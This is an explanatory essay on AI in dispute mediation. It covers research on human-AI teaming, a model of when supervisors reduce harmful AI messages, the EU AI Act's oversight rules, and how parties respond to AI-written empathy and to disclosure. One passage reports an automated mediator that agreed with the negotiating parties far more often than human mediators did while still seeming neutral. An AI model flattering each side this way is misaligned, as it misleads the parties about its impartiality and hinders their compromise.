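Nobody appears to have tested an AI mediator with a human supervisor against the same AI without one. Researchers have run equivalent tests in many other kinds of work, and a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether that would happen in mediation depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, how many the mediator catches, and how often the mediator replaces a good message with a bad one.

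### What 106 experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked alone, an AI worked alone, and the two worked together. In more than 95% of the joint arrangements, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A mediator who approves an AI's messages does much the same thing.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the human-AI pair did better.

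| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the task was a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when the task was to create something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

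The first row shows augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67% of the time. The second row shows no synergy on average.

Mediation includes both kinds of task in the table. Writing to two angry people is a creative task, but approving an AI's message is a decision, because the mediator either sends it or rejects it. Pairs did worse on decisions, so a mediator may add more by writing with the AI than by checking its finished messages. The evidence for a gain on creative tasks is thin, though, because it comes from only 34 results and the interval includes zero.

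It mattered more whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, involving a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. In the hotel review and bird photograph tasks mentioned earlier, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On the reviews, the pair was right 69% of the time, so for every 100 reviews, people introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. On the photographs, the pair was right 90% of the time, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per 100 photographs.

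Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, the novices in the jersey experiments, whose messages outside readers liked less than GPT-4's, would be poor candidates for supervising an AI's wording.

The comparison with the better partner is also a stricter test than a mediation service faces, because the researchers could see after each experiment whether the human or the AI had done better. A service has to choose beforehand, and if it doesn't know which is better, using both may be a reasonable precaution.

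### The update for generative AI

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which includes LLMs, and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same, with human-AI pairs doing better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers.

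AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an AI model from a different company repeat some of the work, and it agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include. Errors by the agents could affect the finer details, but the main result matches the one people compiled by hand in 2024.

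Human-AI pairs did better on both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This favours a centaur arrangement over one in which the mediator approves everything the AI writes. However, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. People recruited online also gained less from AI than other participants, so trained mediators might gain more than the average suggests.

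In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over humans alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true augmentation effect may therefore be smaller than reported. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. None of the experiments appears to have involved a neutral third party in a dispute.

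### A condition for useful supervision

The averages can't tell a service whether its own supervisors help, but a simple calculation shows what it would need to find out. Suppose an AI drafts every message, and a mediator either approves it or replaces it before the parties see it. Four numbers matter:

- **e** is the share of the AI's messages that would do harm, for example by taking sides or revealing a confidence.
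- **d** is the share of these harmful messages that the mediator catches and replaces.
- **f** is the share of good messages that the mediator wrongly replaces.
- **h** is the share of the mediator's replacements that do harm.

Without a mediator, the harmful share is e. With one, the parties still receive the harmful messages that the mediator missed, which are e(1 − d) of the total. The mediator replaces ed harmful messages and (1 − e)f good ones, and a share h of those replacements does harm. So:

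Harm with supervision = e(1 − d) + h[ed + (1 − e)f]

Supervision helps if this is less than e. Subtracting e(1 − d) from both sides gives:

h[ed + (1 − e)f] < ed

The left side is the harm the mediator adds and the right side is the harm the mediator removes.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the balance changes as the AI improves. In each row, the mediator catches 60% of harmful messages (d = 0.6) and replaces 10% of good ones (f = 0.1), and 20% of the replacements do harm (h = 0.2).

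| Harmful AI messages per 100 | Missed by the mediator | Replaced by the mediator | Harmful replacements | Total harmful with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 12 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11 | 2.2 | 3 |

The same mediator reduces harmful messages from 10 per 100 to 7 with the weakest AI, but increases them from 2 to 3 with the best. Because 98 of the best AI's 100 drafts are good, most of the messages the mediator replaces did not need replacing.

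Suppose the mediator's unaided messages would also do harm 20% of the time. In the top row, the pair sends 7 harmful messages, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 20 for the mediator alone, which is synergy. In the bottom row, the pair does much better than the mediator alone but worse than the AI, which is augmentation without synergy. The top row also shows that supervisors can be useful even if they write worse messages than the AI, as long as they recognise enough of its bad ones.

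The condition can also be written as:

ed ÷ [ed + (1 − e)f] > h

For supervision to improve on the AI's work, the messages the mediator replaces must be harmful more often than the replacements are. In the top row, 6 of the 15 replaced messages (40%) were harmful, compared with 20% of the replacements. In the bottom row, only 1.2 of the 11 replaced messages (about 11%) were harmful.

This version is easier to check because a service would need to review only the replaced messages. It could keep the AI's original drafts and ask independent mediators to judge each original and its replacement without knowing which is which.

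Supervisors of a good AI can get better results by intervening less. If the mediator in the bottom row wrongly replaced 2% of good messages instead of 10%, the total would fall to about 1.4 harmful messages per 100, fewer than the AI's 2 when it works alone, even though the mediator would still miss 40% of the harmful ones.

The calculation has three important limitations. It assumes that the mediator acts before the parties read a message, which doesn't happen when an AI leads the mediation and a human is on call. It treats each message separately, so it doesn't count the harm from a series of messages that are each acceptable but together agree with one party too often. It also counts every harmful message equally.

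### Rare but grave errors

In tasks such as reading medical scans and deciding on bail, Vaccaro and colleagues write, it may be worth keeping people involved even when an AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare, very serious mistakes. The same point applies to mediation, where a clumsy sentence does some harm, but a message that discloses where a frightened parent is living could get someone killed.

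For the best AI in the table, supervision raises the number of ordinary harmful messages from 200 to 300 in every 10,000. Suppose the AI would also make 10 grave errors in those messages, and that the mediator would catch 6 of them and make none of their own. Supervision is then worthwhile if preventing one grave error matters more than preventing about 17 ordinary ones. Most people would accept that exchange if the grave error put someone in physical danger, but perhaps not if it meant a buyer lost a $40 refund.

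This argument works only if the mediator catches the grave errors. In the Indiana study of family mediation, mediators recognised violence in 6 of the 20 cases in which a parent had reported it on a private questionnaire. If a supervisor caught grave errors at a similar rate, 3 in 10, one grave error would have to matter more than about 33 ordinary ones for the argument to hold. A service that relies on rare dangers to justify human supervision should test its supervisors on those dangers, because their average performance may be a poor guide to how often they catch them.

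### Why supervisors miss bad messages and replace good ones

People with automation bias accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it, which lowers d. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which people followed an AI's suggestions without looking for more information. They also note that some people dislike automation and ignore good suggestions, which raises f.

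The BCG brand case suggests how large the first effect can be. Roughly one consultant in five would have been right without GPT-4 but was wrong with it. The researchers designed the case to mislead GPT-4, so that rate isn't typical, but it shows that people who know how to do a task can still fail to notice when an AI has done it badly.

An AI's explanations may not make its output easier to check. Consultants who challenged GPT-4 sometimes got a more persuasive defence of the same mistake, and the wider evidence is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update, human-AI pairs outperformed humans working alone by a wider margin when the AI explained its output.

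Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants learned the correct answer after each case.

| What participants received | g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
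| AI explanations without the correct answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and the correct answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model. The first group clearly did worse than the better partner alone. The second may have done better, but its interval includes zero and it accounts for only 24 of the 370 results. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. Otherwise, a good explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing.

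Mediators rarely get this kind of feedback. A party who goes quiet after a message may be reacting to a bad message, thinking, or dealing with an interruption. The mediator also never sees how the party would have reacted to a different message. A mediator could therefore supervise an AI for years without getting much better at recognising its mistakes.

**Time pressure and caseload** probably lower d as well, although nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect in mediation. Suppose a provider supervises 200 active cases, each with 30 AI messages a week. Reading every message for 20 seconds would take about 33 hours a week, not counting time spent on intake chats. A provider with other work to do will skim or skip most of them. If 2% of the messages are harmful, a provider who reads them all will approve about 49 good ones for each bad one, and will have little reason to expect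 a problem in the next.

Live sessions leave even less time, and accepting a suggestion is usually quicker than thinking of something better.

**Loss of skill** could raise h as well as lower d, because a mediator who seldom writes messages may write worse ones when a replacement is needed. Suppose the AI's harmful share is still 10% and the mediator still replaces 10% of good messages. If the mediator's catch rate (d) falls from 60% to 40%, and the harmful share of replacements (h) rises from 20% to 30%, supervision reduces the number of harmful messages only from 10 per 100 to 9.9.

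It is not known whether mediators would lose that much skill. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their results don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. For the master's thesis *What Makes Human-AI Collaboration Work in Organisations*, Kohnen (2026) interviewed 28 people at about 22 firms. The development of junior staff emerged as a major theme, although Kohnen had not set out to study it. These interviews are weak evidence about skill loss, but the same problem could arise in mediation. If an AI takes over the small disputes on which new mediators learn, a service may eventually run short of people able to supervise the AI.

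### Judging before seeing the AI's draft

It may help for mediators to decide what is needed before reading the AI's draft, because their judgement is no longer independent once they have read it. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well documented to produce synergy, whereas people who see the AI's output first often fail to achieve it.

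Suppose a mediator and an AI each decide whether to pause a heated session. The AI is wrong 10% of the time and the mediator 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 sessions, they will both be wrong about twice and disagree about 26 times. The AI will be right in about 18 of those disagreements and the mediator in about 8.

When they disagree, a mediator who always gives in to the AI leaves the pair with the AI's 10 mistakes, and one who always insists leaves it with the mediator's 20. To do better than the AI, the mediator has to treat the disagreement as a reason to find out more, for example by asking one party privately how they are coping. If the mediator had read the AI's recommendation first and gone along with it, fewer disagreements would have come up to prompt that question.

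This takes too long to do for every message, but a mediator could do it at a few important points, such as before the first proposal, after a threat and before the parties sign. One written sentence would be enough, such as "Nadia needs a private conversation before we discuss the schedule."

### Feedback and practice

Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback, so people had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. In three studies with detailed enough data, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had useful information to learn from.

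This suggests that supervisors would improve if they learned the results of their decisions. None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people received feedback, so its effect is uncertain. A service could easily test it by inserting harmful messages into old or simulated cases, having mediators review them, and then showing the mediators what they missed.

The exercise would also estimate d and f. At a catch rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 planted errors and about 7 with 200. Real supervision would probably catch fewer errors, because people who know they are taking a test look harder.

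### Escalation rules

An escalation rule specifies when the AI must stop and hand the case to a person. It might apply when someone mentions violence or a threat involving a child, when a party asks for a human, or when the parties have rejected several proposals.

A good rule sends the mediator the messages that are more likely to contain mistakes. For the AI that produces 2 harmful messages per 100, suppose a rule sends the mediator 10 of the 100, including one of the harmful ones. The harmful share of those 10 is 10%, the same as for the weakest AI in the table, so the mediator reduces the expected number of harmful messages among them from 1 to 0.7. The other harmful message still reaches the parties, which brings the total to 1.7, compared with 2 without supervision and 3 if the same mediator reviews everything. The mediator also reads only a tenth of the messages.

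The numbers are invented, but they show why checking less can produce better results. The benefit depends on the rule picking out messages that are more likely to be harmful. If it sent the mediator 10 messages at random, the mediator would do slightly more harm than good.

Rules also miss problems with no obvious signs, such as a frightened tenant who politely accepts the first offer. So a service should also have mediators read a random sample of cases that appear to be going well, including the intake chats. This won't protect every party, but it would show what the rules are missing.

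A mediation service can also limit what the AI may do. Kohnen concluded from the interviews that defining an AI's task beforehand was more useful than adding warnings to its output. A service could forbid the AI to name a settlement figure or carry information between private chats, so the supervisor would have fewer dangerous messages to catch. The evidence for dividing work in advance is encouraging but thin. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did so, and their average gain over the better partner working alone (g = 0.22) could easily have arisen by chance.

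### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets the strictest rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
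- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system operates. Under Article 26, deployers, who use the system in their work, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

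These duties cover several of the problems described above. For example, a provider with hundreds of cases and no time to read them would have the authority to intervene but arguably not the support. However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors or require anyone to show that supervision reduces harm. A system could have a stop button, a trained supervisor and a warning about automation bias and still do worse than it would unsupervised.

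Having a human make the final decision doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules either. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the law firm Hayes Solicitors summarises this as no "human in the loop" loophole. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give automation bias as part of the reason. Discussing AI lie detectors at borders, the Commission explains that the system's output may strongly influence the officer who formally makes the decision.

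### When dispute resolution counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk AI systems, including those that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts, and those used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution".

According to Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), the draft guidelines set two conditions for dispute resolution outside the courts. The outcome must have legal effects for the parties, and the AI must be meant to help the body resolving the dispute with the facts and the law.

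Arbitration usually meets the first condition because an award is binding. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that mediation typically does not, because its outcome doesn't by itself bind the parties. On this reading, most AI tools for ordinary mediation are not high-risk under this entry, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

It is not entirely clear that mediation services are exempt, because the guidelines leave the question of legal effects to national law. Parties who sign a settlement usually create a contract, which a court may be able to enforce. The arbitration institutions that responded to the draft also thought some mediations might qualify. A draft of their letter, in Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines*, mentions bodies that administer mediation "where the outcome has legal effects for the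 parties". A service whose settlements become enforceable automatically, or after a court approves them, should get legal advice before assuming it is exempt.

If a mediation meets the first condition, the second depends on what the AI does. The European Commission's examples concern courts, but they give some idea of how mediation tools might fare.

| Tool | Likely position if the outcome has legal effects |
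|---|---|
| Predicts how the law applies to the parties' facts | High-risk |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments from a transcript | Possibly high-risk |
| Sorts incoming cases by type | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Transcribes a session or finds a passage in the file | Not high-risk |
| Handles payments, signatures and routine messages | Not high-risk |

This entry doesn't cover the parties' own chatbots or their lawyers' AI tools, even if those affect the negotiation more than the mediator's tools do. It may cover a psychologist or social worker whom a court appoints to write a report, because that person works on the court's behalf.

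Aceris Law considers it unclear whether the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would count as high-risk, since a human reviews and finalises the awards it drafts. It is also unclear who would have to meet the rules. Sixteen arbitration institutions objected in July 2026 that the draft treats them as the body resolving the dispute, although they administer cases and leave the decisions to arbitrators. Mediation organisations that provide an AI tool to independent mediators could face the same question.

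The Act's rules on emotion recognition may affect some mediators more directly. Annex III also covers AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Article 5 prohibits such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The screening agent that Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined would assess tone of voice and facial expressions, so it could be high-risk in a divorce and might be illegal in a dispute between coworkers. These rules do not cover software that looks only at the words in a text chat, because it doesn't use biometric data.

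### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them but left Article 14 unchanged. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws. The Commission could change its draft guidelines before adopting them.

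Article 4, as amended, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the people affected by the AI. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A mediation service might comply by giving its mediators a short course on how LLMs work, but it would learn more about whether they can supervise an LLM by having them practise finding planted errors.

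## How do the parties respond to AI in the process?

A mediator who reviews an AI's messages can look for bias, threats and leaked secrets. The party who receives a message may also care who wrote it. If Nadia asks what time Tom will collect Leo on Friday, a correct answer is equally useful from Tom, the mediator or software. But it matters more who replies if she wants someone to recognise what it was like for Leo to wait forty minutes.

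Whether the words come from a person or an AI matters most for an apology. By apologising, Tom would admit fault and give Nadia some reason to expect better next time. An AI can't do either for Tom, because it wasn't the one that kept Leo waiting. A mediator's acknowledgement requires less, since the mediator is not at fault, but Nadia may still want to believe that the mediator has understood her and cares what happens. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that feeling and caring make social support effective, and that people tend to see AI as incapable of either.

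### The same reply with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who recipients believed wrote it, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. But people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI, according to USC, the researchers' university.

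*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later paper that discusses the experiment, reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when both were labelled accurately. This suggests that a service that is honest about using AI loses the AI's advantage but does no worse than a person. However, the people who wrote the human replies were not mediators, and a skilled mediator might do better than either they or the AI did.

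Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An LLM wrote all the replies to participants' own emotional situations, but the researchers attributed some to a human and some to AI. People found replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, and these replies left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The difference persisted when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived or the LLM that wrote them. It came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

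Professional training may not remove the effect. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a similar drop in ratings among 84 graduate students in clinical psychology after they learned that a machine wrote the text.

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to matter less when the message only has to make an argument. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

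Legal advice may fall somewhere in between. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy discuss experiments in which people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's. When they knew a lawyer had written the advice, they relied on the lawyer more.

People also tend to choose a human when they can, as the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* indicates. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same preference even when people have to wait longer for a human. A party assigned to an AI by a court programme may therefore react worse than one who chose it.

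None of these experiments took place in a dispute. Many of Rubin's participants presumably had strong feelings about their situations, but no opponent was reading the same reply. If Nadia gets a sympathetic message in a joint session, an AI label might make it less comforting to her but also make Tom less likely to see it as favouritism. This is only a guess, but it would be worth testing.

### When a human mediator has help from AI

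The practical question for most mediators is how parties react when a human mediator tells them that AI is helping. There seems to be no published experiment on this with people in a dispute, and the closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice whose author was labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". The table shows how far the average ratings for the other two labels fell below those for "human", in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

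| Rating | "AI" label | "Human + AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.27 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Reliability | 0.28 lower | 0.29 lower |
| Comprehensibility | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" advice would rate its empathy higher than a random reader of the "human + AI" advice only about 57% of the time. But the "human + AI" advice did no better than the "AI" advice, and a second experiment showed the same pattern. The lower reliability ratings suggest that disclosing AI use could make a mediator somewhat less credible in reality testing, when a party has to take an unwelcome forecast seriously.

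The loss may well be smaller in mediation, where parties can watch a mediator work for hours. The readers had little to go on except the advice and its label, and "Human + AI" left them to guess which work the AI did. Nadia might not mind software that takes notes but resent software that writes the mediator's expressions of sympathy. Researchers could test this by telling some parties that the AI takes notes, others that it suggests questions, and others that it drafts the mediator's messages.

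Parties may suspect a mediator of using AI even if the mediator never mentions it. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped with a reply presented as human thought the reply less empathic and supportive. The researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so people may instead have suspected AI because they found the reply cold or generic.

The parties may have the same suspicion about each other. If a platform offers Tom a ready-made apology, Nadia may doubt that he means it even if he writes every word himself. A mediator could instead use the AI to ask Tom what he is sorry for, then have him say it in his own words.

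In at least one case, the parties' scepticism about AI appears to have helped them get past an impasse on their own. The Program on Negotiation describes a lease dispute, mediated by Myer Sankary, in which the landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. He thought this was too high for the guarantor's side but raised it with the lawyers anyway.

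A party can reject an AI's figure without offending the mediator or the other side, which may be why the figure helped. In Lina's case, though, an AI's figure anchored the talks and stalled them, so a mediator can't assume that the parties' scepticism will make a figure harmless. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* suggests that most people probably wouldn't trust an AI's settlement figure even if it were the best offer they were likely to see. It predicts that this will change as lawyers and mediators use AI more openly.

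### Why some parties may prefer a machine

Some parties may trust an AI more because it isn't a person. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy reviewed research on courts and dispute resolution and found that people often value algorithms for consistency, accuracy and impartiality, and humans for empathy and the chance to be heard. Much of this research predates advanced LLMs, so people may now judge AI's social abilities differently.

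Members of the public name similar advantages for AI in mediation, according to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026). Some expected it to process information without bias and reach a fairer decision than a human. Others thought it would do less emotional damage than a court hearing, and some approved of it only if a human was also involved. These answers show the range of opinion but don't predict how people would behave in their own dispute.

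Park (2025), in *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, tested reactions to mediation more directly, in a web experiment with 1,000 people. The experiment tested two uses of AI in mediation attached to a court, with a chatbot as the mediator or an AI as the author of the proposed settlement. Participants were sceptical at first, but much less so after going through the process and reading the proposal. They often judged the AI's proposals fairer and more accurate than human-written ones. Neither use of AI significantly changed how willing they were to accept the proposal or how satisfied they were with the mediation.

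This is the most relevant evidence on perceived fairness, and it suggests that people's opinions of AI mediation may change once they try it. But participants in a web experiment don't have to pay the settlement or see the other side again. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that AI and human mediators are equally acceptable.

In Park's experiment, general explanations increased acceptance when a chatbot was the mediator, but explanations specific to the case backfired when a human had written the proposal. The added detail may have given parties more to argue with. A service should therefore test its explanations before assuming that more detail will build trust.

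Park's participants could refuse the proposal, which may have made them more tolerant of AI. *Can computers be fair?* (Sela, 2018) compared how automated and human-run online processes affect people's sense of procedural justice in both mediation and arbitration. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite the study among the evidence that preferences for AI or humans depend partly on who controls the outcome. It predates LLMs, so its automated process would have been much less conversational than a current chatbot.

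Parties do not have the control over a judge's ruling that they have over a mediated settlement. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave litigants a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

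Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that in this study, beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the fairness gap between human and AI judges, while having a voice explained only 2%. If the same is true of mediation, a service could overcome some objections by letting each party check and correct the AI's summary of their case. But the study measured reactions to judges, whose job is to decide correctly, and a divorcing parent in mediation may care much more about having a voice.

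The evidence that people disclose more to a machine is limited. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which disclosing emotions during a 25-minute conversation had psychological and relational benefits, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Talking to a machine can therefore help, but people may not tell it more than they would tell a person. The earlier primary care trial is more direct evidence, because patients reported partner violence far more often on a private screen than aloud to staff. But those patients were answering fixed questions from a clinic that was there to help them. A party who knows that their answers go to a neutral mediator, who will also meet the other side, may be more guarded.

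Parties can also be wrong to trust that an AI is neutral. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, trust rose by similar amounts with AI and human mediators, even though the AI agreed with the students about twice as often as the human mediators did. An AI that privately agrees with both parties could seem fair to each and still make it harder for them to compromise.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues argue that an AI agent would have to rank the priorities of the mediators, the parties, the host institution and the paying client, and that any ranking will conflict with what at least one of them wants. A party who thinks software is neutral may not ask who chose the ranking.

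### What mediators should tell the parties

Garcia Ayala and colleagues report that draft guidelines for generative AI in mediation have recently appeared but are not yet in force. Most mediation tools probably fall outside the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, so mediators have to rely mainly on their general professional duties.

The Model Standards of 2005 predate LLMs, but they require that parties make an informed choice about the process as well as the outcome. A party who thinks they are writing to a person when an AI is answering has not made an informed choice, so a service has to disclose any AI that interviews or writes to the parties.

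The duty to disclose is less obvious when only the mediator sees the AI's output, since mediators don't tell parties when they use a spell-checker or a question they learned from a textbook. But an LLM that follows a whole session and suggests what to say next influences the process far more, and it may also send the parties' words to an outside company. Some parties would reasonably object to that, so the safer reading of the Standards is that the mediator should tell them.

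The American Bar Association's Opinion 518 mainly addresses what mediators say about offers and the merits of a case. But its reasoning about parties' trust in a neutral's word also supports the view that, at a minimum, a lawyer-mediator should not deny using AI if a party asks.

A mediator who pastes caucus notes into a public chatbot gives them to the company that runs it, even if the other party never sees them. Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* warns that this could breach confidentiality and that privileged information may lose its legal protection, a concern the English judge Sir Colin Birss has also raised. Parties create the same risk if they paste settlement terms into their own AI tools, so the agreement to mediate should cover those tools too.

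*AI Mediation — Ethically Questionable?*, an article on the Cardozo Journal of Conflict Resolution's website, argues that nobody should consider AI mediation bots until AI is secure and confidential. This treats all AI systems alike, but a system that runs on the mediation service's own computers and deletes each session exposes much less information than a public chatbot that stores everything.

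To give informed consent, each party needs to know:

- what the AI will do and what information it will receive;
- who can read that information and how long they will keep it;
- whether the company will use it to train other systems;
- how to refuse, and what happens then.

The mediator should raise these points with each party privately, because refusing AI in front of the other side can look obstructive. If either party refuses, the mediator should be able to continue without it. The parties have a real choice only if refusing doesn't cost them much. If the AI-led service costs a few hundred dollars and the human alternative costs thousands, many people will agree to AI because they can't afford the alternative.

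Before a joint text session, for example, the mediator could tell Nadia and Tom: "I use software that reads our joint chat and suggests questions to me. It never writes to you, and it won't see what you tell me privately. I'll turn it off if either of you prefers." The mediator would then have to keep anything said in the caucuses out of the software, even when that information would improve its suggestions.

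### The cost of disclosure and the risk of concealment

If disclosure makes acknowledgement less effective, a mediator may be tempted to keep the AI secret for the parties' own good. This depends partly on how likely the parties are to find out. Suppose a party's trust in the mediator would be 7 out of 10 if they never learned about the AI, 6.5 if the mediator told them at the start, and 4 if they discovered it halfway through. If p is the chance of discovery, the average trust under concealment is:

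7(1 − p) + 4p = 7 − 3p

This is higher than 6.5 only if p, the probability of discovery, is less than 1/6, or about 17%. Discovery could easily be more likely than that. A mediator might accidentally paste in a note from the AI, or a party's lawyer might recognise the style.

If the chance of discovery is 5% in each case and the cases are independent, a mediator who handles 50 cases a year has a 92% chance of being found out at least once that year. Former clients may then doubt their own agreements.

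The numbers are invented, and concealment could have the better expected outcome if disclosure caused a larger loss or discovery were less likely. The argument from consent doesn't depend on the numbers. A party who would have refused the AI loses that choice if the mediator hides it, even if the party never finds out and gets an excellent settlement. Mediation's legitimacy relies on the parties' consent, so a mediator should accept some loss of comfort or trust to protect that consent.

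The mediator can keep that loss small by using AI mainly for tasks where the parties have little reason to care who did the work, such as formatting the agenda or finding a clause in the contract. For an acknowledgement or a response to an apology, the mediator can stop using the AI and tell the parties so.

### Private help or messages from the AI

When the AI advises the mediator privately, the parties still hear from a person who chose the words and can explain them. If the mediator suggests a rule for late pick-ups and Nadia asks whether it would help, the mediator can give her own view, so it matters little that the rule came from an LLM. It matters more if the mediator copies the LLM's sentence about how painful Nadia's experience sounds, because it implies concern the mediator may not have felt.

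Private help may also improve the wording of a message but make people value the message less if they learn of the help. HAILEY raised the empathy scores of volunteers' replies, but the medical study suggests that people might have discounted those replies if they had known about the AI. Nobody has measured both effects together in a dispute, so the net benefit is uncertain.

When the AI writes to the parties directly, an honest service discloses this in its first message. The disclosure may weaken every expression of sympathy, but the parties won't be surprised later to learn that an AI wrote the messages. This arrangement seems acceptable in a dispute over a deposit, where both sides mainly want the money settled. It is less suitable for separating parents, at least when one of them needs acknowledgement before they can negotiate.

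An AI that writes to the parties can also avoid claiming to share their feelings. "You waited three weeks for a reply and then had to pay for the repair yourself" shows that it has registered the complaint, whereas "I feel terrible about what you went through" may make the reader wonder how software could feel anything. In Rubin's studies, the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, so an AI label may do less harm to accurate restatement. In a joint chat, the AI would have to attribute the account to the party who gave it.

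Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy ask whether, even if parties rated AI and human mediators equally, a society should leave people no chance to deal with a human third party when they resolve a dispute. Satisfaction ratings can't settle that question, but giving each party the right to ask for a person would preserve that chance.

Researchers could measure the effect of disclosing a mediator's private use of AI without deceiving anyone. The parties would agree to join a study in which their mediator might use AI. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half before the session whether the mediator was using it, and tell the others afterwards. Before the second group found out, everyone would rate how heard they felt and how much they trusted the mediator. Because that group would already know the mediator might be using AI, the study would probably underestimate how much disclosure affects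 parties who had never considered it.
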